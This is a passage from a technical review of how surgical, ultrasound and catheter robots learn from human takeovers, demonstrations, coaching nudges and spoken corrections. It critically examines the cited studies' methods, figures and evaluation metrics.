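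With takeovers, the average reward reached 159.8 within 1,000 steps, 31% higher than the 121.8 reached without them. The camera lost the object only twice during training, over three trials. A thousand steps is very few, but much of the learning had already happened in simulation before the person got involved.

Three trials are too few to establish a failure rate. If the average reward includes steps when the person was steering, part of the 31% gain reflects the person's skill and will disappear when the person stops steering. The figures also don't separate the benefit of having a person rescue the camera from the benefit of learning to imitate that person. Testing the robot without help after training, as in the 100 attempts per task for HIL-SERL, gives a better measure of what it learned.

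Tracking is also about the easiest task in surgery for this kind of learning. The guidewire policy had no reward in the phantom, but in tracking, the camera image shows whether the object is in view and how far it is from the centre, which is enough to compute a reward at every step. A person can see a failure coming as the object nears the edge of the image, and can often undo it by turning the camera back. Tasks that use a needle or scissors have few of these advantages.

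Ou and Tavakoli (2023), in *Towards Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Surgical Robots*, also combined real-time human supervision with demonstrations. In *Learning Autonomous Surgical Irrigation and Suction with the da Vinci Research Kit* (2024), they taught the dVRK to rinse and suck away fluid. This time people contributed earlier, by giving demonstrations in a simulator with the dVRK's own handles, and the trained policies were then transferred to the real robot.

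Safety is also the motive for *Safe Navigation for Robotic Digestive Endoscopy via Human Intervention-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The paper deals with robots that steer an endoscope through the gut, where an RL policy without human intervention risks unsafe collisions.

A camera robot can also learn between operations. Colan and colleagues describe one that adapted to surgeons' preferences with experience. In tests on phantoms, operations became shorter from one learning phase to the next, and surgeons adjusted the camera less often. Adjustments are a useful measure because a surgeon who moves the camera was probably unhappy with the view.

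### Surgeons who teach only in advance

Part of the robotic apprentice that Gomaa, Feld and colleagues imagined now exists in simulation. In *Towards a Surgeon-in-the-Loop Ophthalmic Robotic Apprentice using Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Gomaa, Mahdy and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to make the opening cut of a cataract operation. The surgeon makes this cut in the cornea, the clear front of the eye, to reach the clouded lens behind it. Despite the paper's title, surgeons contribute only recorded demonstrations and don't correct the policy while it works. Gomaa and colleagues name learning from live demonstrations as future work.

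Their simulated eye is made of cubes 0.01 mm across, which disappear where the knife cuts. The policy receives pictures from three virtual cameras, the knife's position and its distance from the eye. At each step, it earns

total reward = w × resemblance to the demonstrations + (1 − w) × reward for the cut

GAIL supplies the first part of the reward. The second part rewards cutting the correct tissue and completing the incision, and penalises delay and cutting anything else. Training directly on the detailed eye model failed, so the policy started on a cruder one, where any clean cut in the cornea counted. After five million practice runs, the researchers made four versions of the policy and trained each for another 500,000 runs with a different value of w.

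To represent surgeons' personal styles, the researchers recorded cuts in different parts of the cornea, then measured how often the policy cut in the part that the surgeon had demonstrated:

| Weight on resemblance (w) | Cuts on the left after left-side demonstrations | Cuts on the right after right-side demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 80% |
| 1 | 70% | 84% |

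The left part is smaller, so a cut placed at random would land there 25% of the time. When the two rewards had equal weight, the demonstrations made no difference. When resemblance was the only reward, the policy followed a left-cutting surgeon 70% of the time, but the share of cuts that it completed properly and without damage fell from 99.4% to 83.5%. Failures rose from about 1 in 170 to 1 in 6, which surgeons are unlikely to accept for a cut in the preferred place. This is probably because, with w at 1 in the formula, the policy is penalized for cutting the wrong tissue only if the cut also looks unlike the demonstrations.

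More specific preferences were harder to teach. When the researchers divided the cornea into six sectors, even agents trained purely by imitation made the cut in the demonstrated sector only 18% to 35% of the time, with standard errors of 7 to 20 percentage points.

A surgeon's live takeovers could in principle be added to the demonstrations that GAIL uses for comparison. They could not be used directly in the RL part, because its algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), unlike SAC, is designed to learn from the current policy's own actions. The bigger obstacle is the number of practice cuts. If each of the 500,000 cuts took ten seconds, a surgeon would have to watch for 58 days without a break.

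In *Human-in-the-loop Embodied Intelligence with Interactive Simulation Environment for Surgical Robot Learning*, Long, Wei and colleagues (2023) built much of what a live correction would need, but used it for demonstrations. They added two haptic input devices, which stand in for the surgeon's handles, to SurRoL, an open-source simulator compatible with the dVRK. At each step, the software records how far the hand has moved and turned since the previous step. The policy's actions have the same form, so replacing them with a person's movements during a run should be straightforward. In the experiment, however, people recorded all their demonstrations in advance. The software kept these in a separate buffer, as HIL-SERL does, but added no takeovers to it during training.

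The policy first copies the demonstrations, then trains by RL to minimise

−Q(s, π(s)) + (distance between the policy's action and the human's)²

with the first term averaged over the policy's own experience and the second over the demonstrations. The first term favours whatever leads to success, and the second keeps the policy close to the human.

The test task was to pick up a needle and carry it to a target. Four medical students trained in robotic surgery gave 100 demonstrations in total, four engineering students gave another 100, and a script that planned straight-line movements produced 100 more. After 2,000 practice attempts, policies trained on the medical students' demonstrations succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 66% for the engineers' and 43% for the script's. After 4,000 attempts, the figures were 99%, 87% and 93%, so human demonstrations did not always lead to better results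 than scripted ones. Expertise made the biggest difference early on, which matters most where practice is hard to obtain.

The medical students' demonstrations were no faster or more direct than the others. All three sets averaged between 109 and 117 steps and about 12 cm of movement. In videos of the half-trained policies, Long and colleagues also saw that those trained on human demonstrations could try again and succeed after fumbling the needle, whereas those trained on the script could not. They give an example of this rather than a count, but it fits the argument that a policy needs demonstrations of people recovering from mistakes.

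RL also made the policy faster than the medical students who taught it. The fully trained policy needed about 15 steps, compared with their 113. Its needle path was about as long as theirs, so it must have moved the needle faster or paused less. Long and colleagues list learning from human feedback as a future direction.

### Adapting to the surgeon's cut

Some robots respond to a surgeon's live movements without the surgeon correcting anything. When a surgeon cuts soft tissue, someone has to hold it taut, because slack tissue is hard to cut cleanly and overstretched tissue can tear. How hard to pull depends on how stretchy the tissue is, which varies between patients and changes as the cut gets longer.

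Strohmeyer, Park and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem on the dVRK in *A Semi-Autonomous Data-Driven Shared Control Framework for Robotic Manipulation and Cutting*. The surgeon cuts, and the robot adjusts the tension in response. According to Colan and colleagues, the method worked in 25 experiments on silicone phantoms without prior knowledge of the material's properties. They call it model-free, which here means that it needs no model of the tissue.

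A simple controller of this kind could measure the effect of its own pull. Suppose the aim is to shift a spot on the tissue by 3 mm, and the spot has moved 0.6 mm for each millimetre of pull, so the robot pulls 5 mm. As the surgeon cuts further, less tissue resists, and the spot moves 0.75 mm per millimetre. A 5 mm pull would now shift it by 3.75 mm, so the controller updates its estimate and reduces the pull to 4 mm.

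The controller in this example adapts quickly within the procedure because it has only one number to revise. But the surgeon has not told the robot what it should have done. The controller reacted to the cut as it would to any other change in the tissue. If the surgeon would prefer a looser hold, the measurements would not show it, and someone would have to change the 3 mm target.

Colan and colleagues discuss the method as a way around a shortage of data. Recordings of individual surgical skills exist, but a robot assistant has to learn behaviour that depends on what another person does. Simulators cannot supply the missing data because none covers everything people might do. Another study in their review used RL to train simulated partners for a shared task. When people then controlled the grippers and the policy controlled the cautery, a tool that cuts with heat, every run succeeded. The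 team still found human behaviour hard to model accurately.

Takeovers are hard to simulate because they depend on when a person becomes worried and what that person then does. Even so, earlier work on robots that request help mostly used simulated tasks and simulated supervisors, according to *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which studied real takeovers on a dVRK.

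### Keeping the rescue and retraining afterwards

Another approach is to collect real takeovers and train on them later. *SurgeCount* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for sponge counting, which surgical teams do before closing a wound to make sure no sponge is left inside. The study used two small, low-cost robot arms on a tabletop, with red ink in place of blood. The arms had to separate three tangled sponges and put them one at a time into numbered slots, in order.

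The policy was a version of π0, an existing model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The researchers trained it on demonstrations of eleven short skills, then let it run while an operator watched. When it began to fail, the operator steered the arms back to a position from which the policy could recover, and stopped there. The researchers discarded the policy's failed actions, added the operator's correction to the demonstrations and trained the policy further. They call this offline DAgger, which is close to the human-gated version.

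The camera policy learned while people were taking over, and its reward could show whether a person's movement had worked. Kim and colleagues used no reward, so their policy can learn from a rescue what to do once it is in trouble, but not which action caused the trouble. RLIF would have penalised the action that Kim and colleagues discarded. However, training after the rescues gives researchers time to remove bad ones and test the new policy before anyone relies on it. Ending each rescue early also saves the operator's time.

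In 20 trials, the full system filled 47 of 60 slots correctly and completed 12 counts. The best of four rival policies filled 27 slots and completed 3 counts. The gap comes from how the full system chooses its next movement. It does not measure the value of the rescues, because all five methods trained on them. After each short skill, the system's vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, checks the result and picks the next skill according to a protocol the operator wrote. With a minimal version of the protocol, the system completed only 5 counts.

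The rival policies had learned from the same rescues and still failed most of the time, probably because the rescues improved single movements, such as grasping a thread, but taught little about the order of the steps or when to check them. A surgeon who corrects only hand movements might run into the same limit on a long procedure.

During the trials, the vision-language model handled failures by sending an arm back to release the sponge and try again. The arms stayed still during each query, which took about 9 seconds on average. With roughly 24 queries per trial, they were stopped for about three and a half minutes. This delay does little harm when the sponges are on a tray, but it would be unacceptable if the robot were holding a bleeding vessel.

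### How much surgical RL has left the simulator

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies of RL, imitation learning and related methods. Most of the evidence came from simulation, and no study reported an RL policy acting autonomously inside a living person. Only seven studies reported paired results from simulation and a real robot, on tasks such as holding back tissue, steering guidewires and cutting. Success rates on the real robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower.

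A loss of 50 points is a strong reason to keep training after the move to a real robot, which is when Ou, Zargarzadeh and Tavakoli introduced takeovers. It is also a reason for caution, because a policy that performs badly when first moved to the robot will make many mistakes while it learns. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies used explicit safety constraints, verified safety mathematically or ran tests designed to match regulations.

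The review does not show how many studies used live human feedback, because Shahid and colleagues did not record whether anyone intervened during training. They recorded each study's robot, task, type of learning, reward, training environment, performance measures and data. They classed the learning as online RL, offline RL, imitation learning or a hybrid of demonstrations and RL, and a study with takeovers could fall under several of these. The lack of a separate category for live feedback is weak evidence that it is not a major branch of the field.

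The review's selection rules could also have excluded some relevant work. It is based on searches run between January and May 2025, with only a few studies added from early 2026. It included preprints only if they had appeared before May 2024 and had at least 50 citations. It also left out studies that used an existing algorithm, such as GAIL or DAgger, without adapting it to surgery, so it would have missed a study that used unchanged human-gated DAgger on a dVRK.

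The 2023 camera experiment, with its three trials, still appears to be the main evidence on da Vinci-type robots that learn by RL while a person takes over. More recent work with takeovers has not clearly gone further. Kim and colleagues used imitation learning after the session rather than RL during it.

The shortage has practical reasons. Every takeover requires transferring control between the robot and a surgeon in the middle of a task, and Shahid and colleagues list doing this safely as an unsolved problem. Letting go of a button is enough to stop a guidewire, but an arm holding tissue under tension has to keep holding it during the transfer.

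Much of the field's progress has also come from faster simulation. Simulators that run on graphics processors generate 100 to 1,000 times as much experience as older ones, far more than anyone could watch. A person can supervise one robot in real time for perhaps a few hours, so takeovers are practical mainly after a policy has done most of its learning in simulation.

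## Correcting an ultrasound probe or a catheter

A person can supervise a robot's training without watching it the whole time. In *Coaching a Robotic Sonographer*, Raina, Balakuntala and colleagues (2024) trained an ultrasound robot on a physical phantom of the bladder for up to eight hours, while an expert occasionally stopped it and moved the probe by hand. They modelled this on how trainee sonographers learn, by watching experts and then practising while a supervisor interrupts when necessary. This kind of teaching suits ultrasound because the probe stays outside the body, where a person can take hold of it, whereas the tip of a catheter is out of reach and has to be corrected in another way.

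### Coaching an ultrasound robot

A robot arm held the probe against the phantom. At each step, the policy chose where to place the probe within an area of 10 by 6 cm, how to tilt and turn it, and how hard to press, from 5 to 30 newtons. Thirty newtons is about the weight of 3 kg. A neural network from the group's earlier work on bladder images converted each image into 2,048 numbers, which the policy used as its observation. The same network graded the image from 1 to 5, and the software assigned a grade of 0 if the probe was pressing too lightly for proper contact. With q for the grade, the reward for image quality was

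reward = 10 × (1 if q is 5, otherwise 0) + q/5

An image of grade 5 earns a reward of 11, while one of grade 4 earns only 0.8. This strongly rewards finding the best view but gives the policy little guidance towards it, because improving an image from grade 2 to grade 3 adds only 0.2. Good images also require a narrow combination of position, angle and force. The robot practised with SAC, starting each attempt from a random pose and stopping when it got a good image or after 50 steps. Without coaching, it often chose poses and forces that gave poor images.

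When the expert steps in, the training program pauses the arm. The expert presses a button on the robot's wrist to free the arm, then adjusts the probe's position, angle or pressure by hand until the network grades the image 4 or higher. The software then updates the policy, and training resumes from the step where it stopped.

A nudge corrects one point on the probe's path, but the points just before and after it probably need correcting too. The software therefore spreads the nudge along the path. It uses a curve that minimises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, so that the movement stays smooth. Suppose the expert moves the probe 10 mm to the left. If the shift starts and ends at rest, it follows

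shift = 10 mm × (10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵)

where τ runs from 0 at the start of the affected stretch to 1 at the point of the nudge. A quarter of the way along, the path moves by 1 mm, halfway by 5 mm, and three-quarters of the way by 9 mm. After the nudge, the shift fades out in the same way. The size of the nudge determines how long the affected stretch is.

The robot can then travel along the new path and record its observations. One push provides training examples for a series of situations, though the expert demonstrated what to do in only one. If the probe was already well placed just before the push, the smoothing will move it away from that position.

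These examples go into a coach buffer, separate from the main replay buffer, and the reward changes to

total reward = w₁ × image quality + w₂ × coach bonus + w₃ × smoothness

The coach bonus is a small reward for reaching situations on the corrected path, and the smoothness term penalises abrupt changes in pose or force. The software chooses the weights so that the corrected path scores higher than the original one. A correction in this method therefore also changes what the robot is rewarded for, whereas HIL-SERL, the two-buffer method that learned to insert memory cards, keeps rewarding the same outcome however people correct it.

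In principle, this lets a sonographer overrule the image-quality network, for instance when it gives a high grade to an image that is useless for diagnosis. The experiment could not show whether that works, because coaching ended once the same network's grade was high enough.

The last part of the update pulls the policy towards the coach's actions directly. The software fits a simple policy to the examples in the coach buffer, with a bell curve of likely actions for each situation. It then adds a penalty to SAC's usual loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the robot's distribution of actions is from the coach's. For two bell curves with the same spread, the penalty is

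(difference between the averages)² ÷ (2 × spread²)

Suppose the robot would hold the probe upright, the coach would tilt it by 6 degrees, and the spread is 3 degrees. The penalty is then 2, and it falls to 0.5 once the robot has learned to tilt the probe by 3 degrees. The penalty therefore pulls the robot toward the coach's action most strongly where the two disagree most. This works like copying, since the penalty does not depend on the quality of the resulting image. The image-quality reward still applies, so the policy can depart from the coach where another action earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

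Raina and colleagues derive their method by assuming that the coach has a goal the robot cannot observe. In their model, the probability that the coach makes a certain nudge is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the total reward expected from the robot's own action plus the nudge. A nudge that raises the expected reward by 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Each nudge is therefore evidence about the goal. The exact calculation is usually intractable for continuous movements, so the method approximates it with the smoothed path, the coach bonus and the KL penalty. The method differs from the similarly named COACH, which learns from praise and blame. Raina and colleagues criticise COACH for needing a lot of feedback and for ignoring what an expert can convey by moving the robot.

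### What a few nudges achieved

The researchers trained one policy without coaching and three with coaching at fixed intervals. They ran each policy ten times, for up to 50 steps a run, and counted the images graded 4 or 5. The last two columns show the errors in the probe's position and force at its best step on the first phantom.

| Coaching | Steps to converge | Good images, first phantom | Good images, second phantom | Position error | Force error |
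|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not converged at 200,000 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 32 mm | 8.2 N |
| Every 20,000 steps | About 150,000 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 23 mm | 3.5 N |
| Every 10,000 steps | About 120,000 | 15.3 | 12.3 | 11 mm | 2.5 N |
| Every 5,000 steps | About 100,000 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 5 mm | 0.7 N |

These gains required very little work from the expert. The intervals imply only about 7, 12 and 20 coaching sessions before the three policies converged. At 200,000 steps in eight hours, the policy coached most often converged in about four hours, with a session every 12 minutes.

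Raina and colleagues state the gain on the first phantom as 74.4%, which greatly understates it, because they divided the increase, from 2.1 good images to 8.2, by the new value instead of the old one. The number of good images rose nearly fourfold with the least coaching and tenfold with the most. Their figure of 25% faster learning is also a minimum, because it compares 150,000 steps with 200,000, when they stopped training the uncoached policy before it had converged.

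The additional good images came mainly from finding the right view sooner. On the first phantom, the three coached policies got their first good image around steps 35, 20 and 10, and in each case roughly half of the remaining steps also gave good images. More frequent coaching got the robot to the view faster but did not make it noticeably better at staying there, which a sonographer would need in order to measure the bladder.

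It is less clear which part of the method caused the improvement. The uncoached policy trained on the image-quality reward alone, while the coached ones also had the coach bonus and a penalty for abrupt movements. Some of the improvement might have come from that penalty, which needs no expert. Raina and colleagues did not test the smoothed paths, the new reward and the KL term separately, and they report one policy for each coaching interval. The network that graded the test images also supplied the reward, so a policy could score well by exploiting the network's mistakes. The position and force errors, which are a useful check on this, also fell.

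On the second phantom, made by adding a layer of gel to the first, the policies did somewhat worse but ranked in the same order. Real patients differ from one another far more than the two phantoms did. They also breathe and move, and they would object to hours of testing at different pressures.

### Ultrasound robots that take direction but do not learn from it

Raina and colleagues found no earlier ultrasound robot that had involved experts in real time during training. Most work that used experts' knowledge relied on recordings. In *Intelligent Robotic Sonographer* (2023), Jiang, Bi and colleagues inferred a reward from a few recorded scans. Sonographers often pass the right view and come back to it, so Jiang and colleagues ranked images by the probe's position. An earlier method had assumed that later images in a scan are better because the sonographer is heading for the right view. Jiang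 and colleagues then trained a network on pairs of images to predict how much the expert would value each one.

Jiang and colleagues' robot first scans the area to build a 3D picture, which software uses to simulate the images from other probe positions. The robot moves to the position with the highest predicted reward and makes small adjustments there. The researchers tested it on a vessel phantom and, ex vivo, on a chicken heart and a lamb kidney. They also tested the reward network, but not the robot, on images of volunteers' carotid arteries. They chose not to use RL to steer the probe because it needs a lot of contact with the patient and performs poorly when conditions change. They cite an earlier RL system that succeeded in 92% of simulated attempts with patients from its training data but only 46% with new ones.

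A drop like that is a good argument for coaching, since a sonographer could correct the robot on a patient unlike any it had trained on. Nobody seems to have tried this yet, and newer work still relies on recordings. *From Freehand Demonstrations to Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound* (2026) describes a way to record experts as they scan by hand, with no robot present, and train a robot on the recordings. Fixed rules place the probe over the right part of the body, and the learned policy does the scanning.

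Other recent systems accept live direction from a clinician without learning from it. The robot in *A Unified Interaction Control Framework for Safe Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2024) gives way when a doctor deliberately pushes it. It has to distinguish these pushes from accidental bumps by the doctor and movements by the patient, and react differently to each. It would lose contact with a shifting patient if it gave way to every force, but the doctor would struggle to guide it if it resisted them all. Mistaking a bump for a correction is a worse problem in coaching, because the robot would learn from the mistake. Raina and colleagues avoided this by having the expert press a button.

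Clinicians can also direct a probe without touching it. In *Gaze-Guided Robotic Vascular Ultrasound Leveraging Human Intention Estimation* (2025), an eye tracker follows where the operator looks on the ultrasound image. Because people's eyes wander, software estimates which vessel the operator is interested in and outlines it, and the robot moves the probe to centre that vessel in the image. The researchers tested the whole system on an arm phantom. In *EmbodiedUS-FS* (2026), a doctor gives spoken instructions. A slow planner turns them into stages of an examination, while a fast controller keeps adjusting the probe in response to the image, the contact force and the patient's movements.

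All of these are action corrections, and it may often be right for the robot not to learn from them. A doctor who looks at the smaller of two arteries wants to see that artery in that patient. If the robot learned from the glance, it might start looking for the smaller artery in every patient. Raina and colleagues did not have to separate one-time requests from corrections the robot should learn from, because their coach always wanted a clear picture of the bladder.

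### A chosen pose at every fork

A clinician cannot push a catheter's tip into place by hand, but can specify where it should be. Wang and colleagues based their correction method for the renal arteries on this. Between forks in the arteries, the policy controls how far to push and turn the catheter. At a fork, the software fetches an image of the catheter in a pose an expert selected, compares it with the current camera image, and measures how far the tip has to move and turn. A fuzzy controller then adjusts the catheter until the errors in position and angle are small.

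A fuzzy controller uses overlapping categories instead of sharp thresholds. In this one, the category for small rotation errors centres on 30 degrees and the category for large ones on 60, and membership in each falls to zero 30 degrees from its centre. An error of 40 degrees is therefore two-thirds small and one-third large. If the rule for small errors calls for a turn of 20 degrees and the rule for large ones a turn of 50, the controller turns the catheter by ⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 50 = 30 degrees, then checks the next image and repeats. The real controller also uses the position error.

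For the first 50 attempts, called episodes, the policy trained with SAC alone. After that, the controller began to step in at forks, and the reward gradually came to include GAIL's reward for resembling an expert. The weight on GAIL was designed to rise from 0 to 0.5 over 300 episodes and to pass 0.25 halfway through. To separate the contributions, the researchers also trained policies with only one of the two additions:

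| Method | Successful episodes out of 300 | Success rate | Average distance from the expert's pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 134 | 44.67% | 98.55 pixels |
| SAC with expert correction | 154 | 51.33% | 86.90 pixels |
| SAC with GAIL | 161 | 53.67% | 149.53 pixels |
| SAC with both | 177 | 59.00% | 82.58 pixels |

The expert poses added about 7 percentage points to plain SAC and about 5 to SAC with GAIL. GAIL alone added 9, so imitating recorded examples helped slightly more than correcting the catheter at the forks.

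Wang and colleagues count an episode as successful only if the catheter reaches the target in that episode, the five before it and the five after it. These success rates can therefore be lower than the share of episodes in which the catheter reached the target. A policy that failed only on every eleventh attempt would score zero, because it would never reach the target eleven times in a row.

With this definition, the success rate measures little besides how fast the policy learned. SAC converged after 166 episodes and had 134 successes, and the full method converged after 123 and had 177. Each pair adds up to 300, as do the figures for TD3, another RL algorithm the researchers tested. Apparently every episode after convergence counted as a success and every episode before it as a failure. The figures therefore do not show how often the trained policy misses its target. It may hardly ever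 miss, even though the full method's success rate is 59%.

If the other two methods follow the same pattern, SAC converged after 146 episodes with expert correction and after 139 with GAIL, so the correction saved 20 episodes on its own and 16 when added to GAIL. An episode took about a minute, so the saving would be about 16 to 20 minutes in two to three hours of training. The researchers seem to have trained each version once, and RL runs vary enough that a difference of 20 episodes could be due to chance.

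The distance from the expert's pose is better evidence that the correction had an effect. It fell with correction and rose sharply with GAIL alone, so imitation seems to have helped the catheter reach the target without making it take the forks as the expert would. However, the controller is designed to move the catheter to the expert's pose, so a smaller distance is expected and does not show that the policy learned to take the forks properly. According to the text, expert manoeuvres inform the policy's updates, but the published pseudocode has no step that stores the controller's movements for the policy to learn from. A test with the controller switched off after training would have shown whether the policy had learned this.

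### How "online" was the expert?

Wang and colleagues call their method "online expert correction", but the expert's input seems to have been prepared before training. The software takes its target poses from a predefined library, and the pseudocode lists the expert's image among the inputs needed before training starts. However, one passage describes an expert who chooses a target pose when the catheter reaches a fork. Much of the rest of the system did run live, since the policy learned on the physical robot and the controller responded to each new image.

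The controller also takes over at every fork, whether or not the policy is about to make a mistake, so its takeovers don't show which of the policy's actions were wrong. This makes it closer to a standing instruction than a correction. If a clinician took over only when the catheter was heading the wrong way, the takeovers would identify the policy's mistakes, and RLIF, the method that treats takeovers as penalties, could learn from them.

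A library of poses has a practical advantage over a live expert because consulting it is free and tires no one. However, it needs a suitable pose for every fork in the arteries, which vary from patient to patient.

The experiment also gave the software a much better view than a clinician has. An ordinary industrial camera filmed the catheter through transparent silicone at 10 frames a second, and the vessel walls were always visible. On X-ray, vessels show up only for a few seconds after an injection of contrast dye. A correction that depends on finding the fork and measuring the catheter's angle to it would be harder to make on those images.

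### Catheter policies that get their expertise in advance

A library of poses is only one way to supply experts' knowledge before the catheter moves. Other groups have put it into the training data, the reward, or a separate layer of software that checks the policy's actions.

Barnes, Kim and colleagues (2025) used recorded rescues in *Towards Autonomous Soft Robotic Endovascular Navigation via Imitation Learning*. Their robot was a soft tube, 5 mm across, that bent when a pump filled it with fluid. It had to reach an aneurysm, a bulge in a vessel wall, by moving through flat, 3D-printed mazes that each had one main fork. Software made the camera's view resemble an X-ray image, in which the vessels appeared only after a simulated injection of dye.

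The researchers first recorded 218 ordinary demonstrations and 142 recoveries, in which the robot started in a bad position, such as in the wrong branch or past the target. They trained a policy on these and ran it on the training mazes. Whenever it failed, they paused it, steered the robot to the target by hand and recorded only the recovery. This is DAgger with takeovers, and it added 287 recoveries. The policy learned from them only when the researchers retrained it afterwards.

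The finished policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts on mazes built from new parts. A version trained without any recoveries succeeded 4 times, and one trained with half of them succeeded 11 times. This is unusually direct evidence that a policy needs examples of people getting out of trouble, although the version trained without recoveries may also have had only a third as much data. These comparisons do not separate the two kinds of recovery among the 429, so they do not show whether the 287 rescues from the policy's own failures helped more than the 142 recoveries the researchers staged. Staged recoveries would be much easier to collect, because nobody has to watch a policy until it fails.

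The person steering could press a button to inject dye for a better picture, and the policy learned from the demonstrations when to do this as well as how to move the catheter. Dye is toxic, so clinicians have to limit it. On the new mazes, the policy did better than versions that injected dye on a fixed schedule, which succeeded in 9 or 10 of 18 attempts. A takeover can also teach a policy when to get a better picture, if the clinician first responds to trouble by doing that rather than moving the catheter, but methods that record only movements would miss this.

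Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Prior Knowledge-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Method Enhancing Autonomous Guidewire Navigation*, built prior knowledge into the reward. Their policy could push or pull a simulated guidewire by 2 mm or turn it by 5 degrees, and it earned reward for getting closer to a target in the veins of the liver. The trained policy failed all 50 tests when the reward measured straight-line distance, but succeeded in 49 when the reward measured distance along the vessels. Giving the policy a simplified description of the wire's situation raised this to 50.

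A reward based on straight-line distance can penalise the correct choice at a fork. Suppose the target is 3 cm away in a straight line but 9 cm away along the vessel, because the correct branch first curves outwards. Entering that branch increases the straight-line distance, so the policy loses reward. A wrong branch that points at the target earns reward until the wire reaches a dead end. Even if an expert corrected this mistake at every attempt, the reward would keep reinforcing it, whereas a better reward removes the mistake without any corrections.

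The choice of reward therefore matters when judging any study of live correction. If the uncorrected policy was trained with a misleading reward, corrections will look very valuable, even if a map of the vessels might have worked as well. Yang and colleagues tested only in simulation and in a single model of the liver's veins. They also calculated the distances on a flat projection, where two vessels that cross can appear to join.

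*Learning Expert Strategy for Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Intervention via Decoupled Procedural Execution* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also builds in its expert strategy beforehand. A policy trained with SAC in simulation proposes how to push and turn the guidewire. A second program predicts where the wire would go over the next few steps and looks for the movements closest to the proposal that stay within limits on speed, bending and distance from the centre of the vessel. The robot makes the first of these movements, then the process repeats. The second program in effect corrects the policy at every step, but the policy does not learn from the corrections.

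Chen and colleagues also varied the weight given to the correcting program's actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A weight of 0.1 worked best. Success stayed above 85% up to a weight of 0.5, then fell from 70% to 40% as the weight increased further. The program could stay within the limits but couldn't determine which way to go, so too much weight on its corrections overrode the policy's choice of direction. A clinician who knows which way to go might do better with full control, but one who corrected only the small movements could do similar harm.

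In simulation, the combined system succeeded in 96% to 98% of runs, depending on the vessel, compared with 90% to 94% for SAC alone. On a silicone phantom at body temperature, it succeeded in 18 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from just under 70% to almost 99%. The system also needed about twice as many steps on the phantom as in simulation. The tip never crossed the safety boundary, but the limits apply only to the tip's position in the camera image, and the rest of a guidewire can also press on a vessel wall.

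*Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* uses the word "expert" even more loosely, to refer to a program. Its Expert Navigation Network is an RL policy trained in a simulator using images, motion data and contact forces. Other policies then learn by imitating its runs.

### What training in advance leaves uncorrected

Success in simulation poorly predicts how these policies will do in a phantom. Robertshaw and colleagues tested a policy that plans ahead using a world model, which is a learned prediction of what each action will do. It succeeded in 58% of simulated runs and 68% of phantom runs under X-ray. SAC succeeded in 60% of the phantom runs, which the researchers considered comparable. The world-model policy took more direct routes than SAC but was slower.

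Fischer and colleagues' thrombectomy policy fell from 81% in simulation to 23% in the phantom, although both were modelled on the same patient's arteries. Chen and colleagues' system lost only about 8 percentage points. The difference may be due more to the tests than to the methods. Fischer and colleagues used real X-ray images and a route of about 42 cm through difficult anatomy, and their policy received only a few coordinates. Chen and colleagues used a high-resolution camera, and their policy received the whole image.

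These gaps are the best argument for correcting a policy on the physical system. Fischer and colleagues' simulator could not reproduce the real robot's friction and delays, and a clinician's takeovers would at least have exposed the policy to the situations they caused. Yet no catheter study has compared live correction with knowledge supplied in advance on the same task. The closest comparison is from Wang and colleagues, who found that stored expert poses and recorded examples helped by similar amounts.

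Clinicians also make some corrections that none of these policies could learn. *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026) describes RL policies that steered instruments through a phantom of one patient's arteries. It concludes that such control without human intervention does not fit current ethical, legal and regulatory frameworks, and that it should assist operators instead. A neuroradiologist with ten years' experience as a consultant tried the set-up and confirmed that in practice a clinician would use a different catheter, with a slightly bent tip or a reverse curve. The researchers suggest that this change might improve success on the left side of the neck. A policy that can only push, pull and twist the catheter already in the robot cannot follow that advice, whichever learning rule it uses.

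## Spoken corrections in surgery

A policy that takes in only images or coordinates cannot use verbal advice, such as the neuroradiologist's suggestion to use a different catheter. Some newer robots can use such advice because their designers split the policy in two. A *high-level policy* takes in the camera images and chooses an instruction, such as "place the second clip". A *low-level policy* takes in the instruction and the images and produces the movement. Since the instruction is in ordinary language, a person can replace it by speaking, without touching the controls.

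Spoken correction suits an operating theatre, where the surgeon's hands and eyes are usually busy. It also avoids the transfer of control that makes takeovers difficult, because the low-level policy keeps controlling the arm while the surgeon speaks.

### From a sentence to a training example

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, developed the method on a two-armed robot that did household jobs. Their override rule is short:

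movement = low-level policy(images, the person's words), if the person has spoken

movement = low-level policy(images, the high-level policy's words), otherwise

The high-level policy normally picks a new instruction every four seconds, using a few images from the last few seconds. A person who sees the gripper heading for the wrong place says "stop", then something like "move a bit to the left", and the low-level policy carries that out.

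The spoken instruction is an action correction, but it also becomes training data. The software stores the person's words with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the person spoke, to allow for reaction time. After a round of feedback, the researchers retrain the high-level policy on these corrections and its original data, which makes it more likely to give the same instruction in a similar situation. This is human-gated DAgger in which the person corrects with sentences instead of movements. Because the retraining comes afterwards, it is a between-procedure update.

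The stored correction contains no movement data and the low-level policy stays fixed throughout, so the robot can learn when to move left but not how to do it better. If "a bit" makes the gripper travel 10 mm when 4 mm would have been right, further corrections will not change that distance.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues did the opposite with their sponge-counting robot. They used the operators' rescues to retrain its movements, but not the language model that chose among them.

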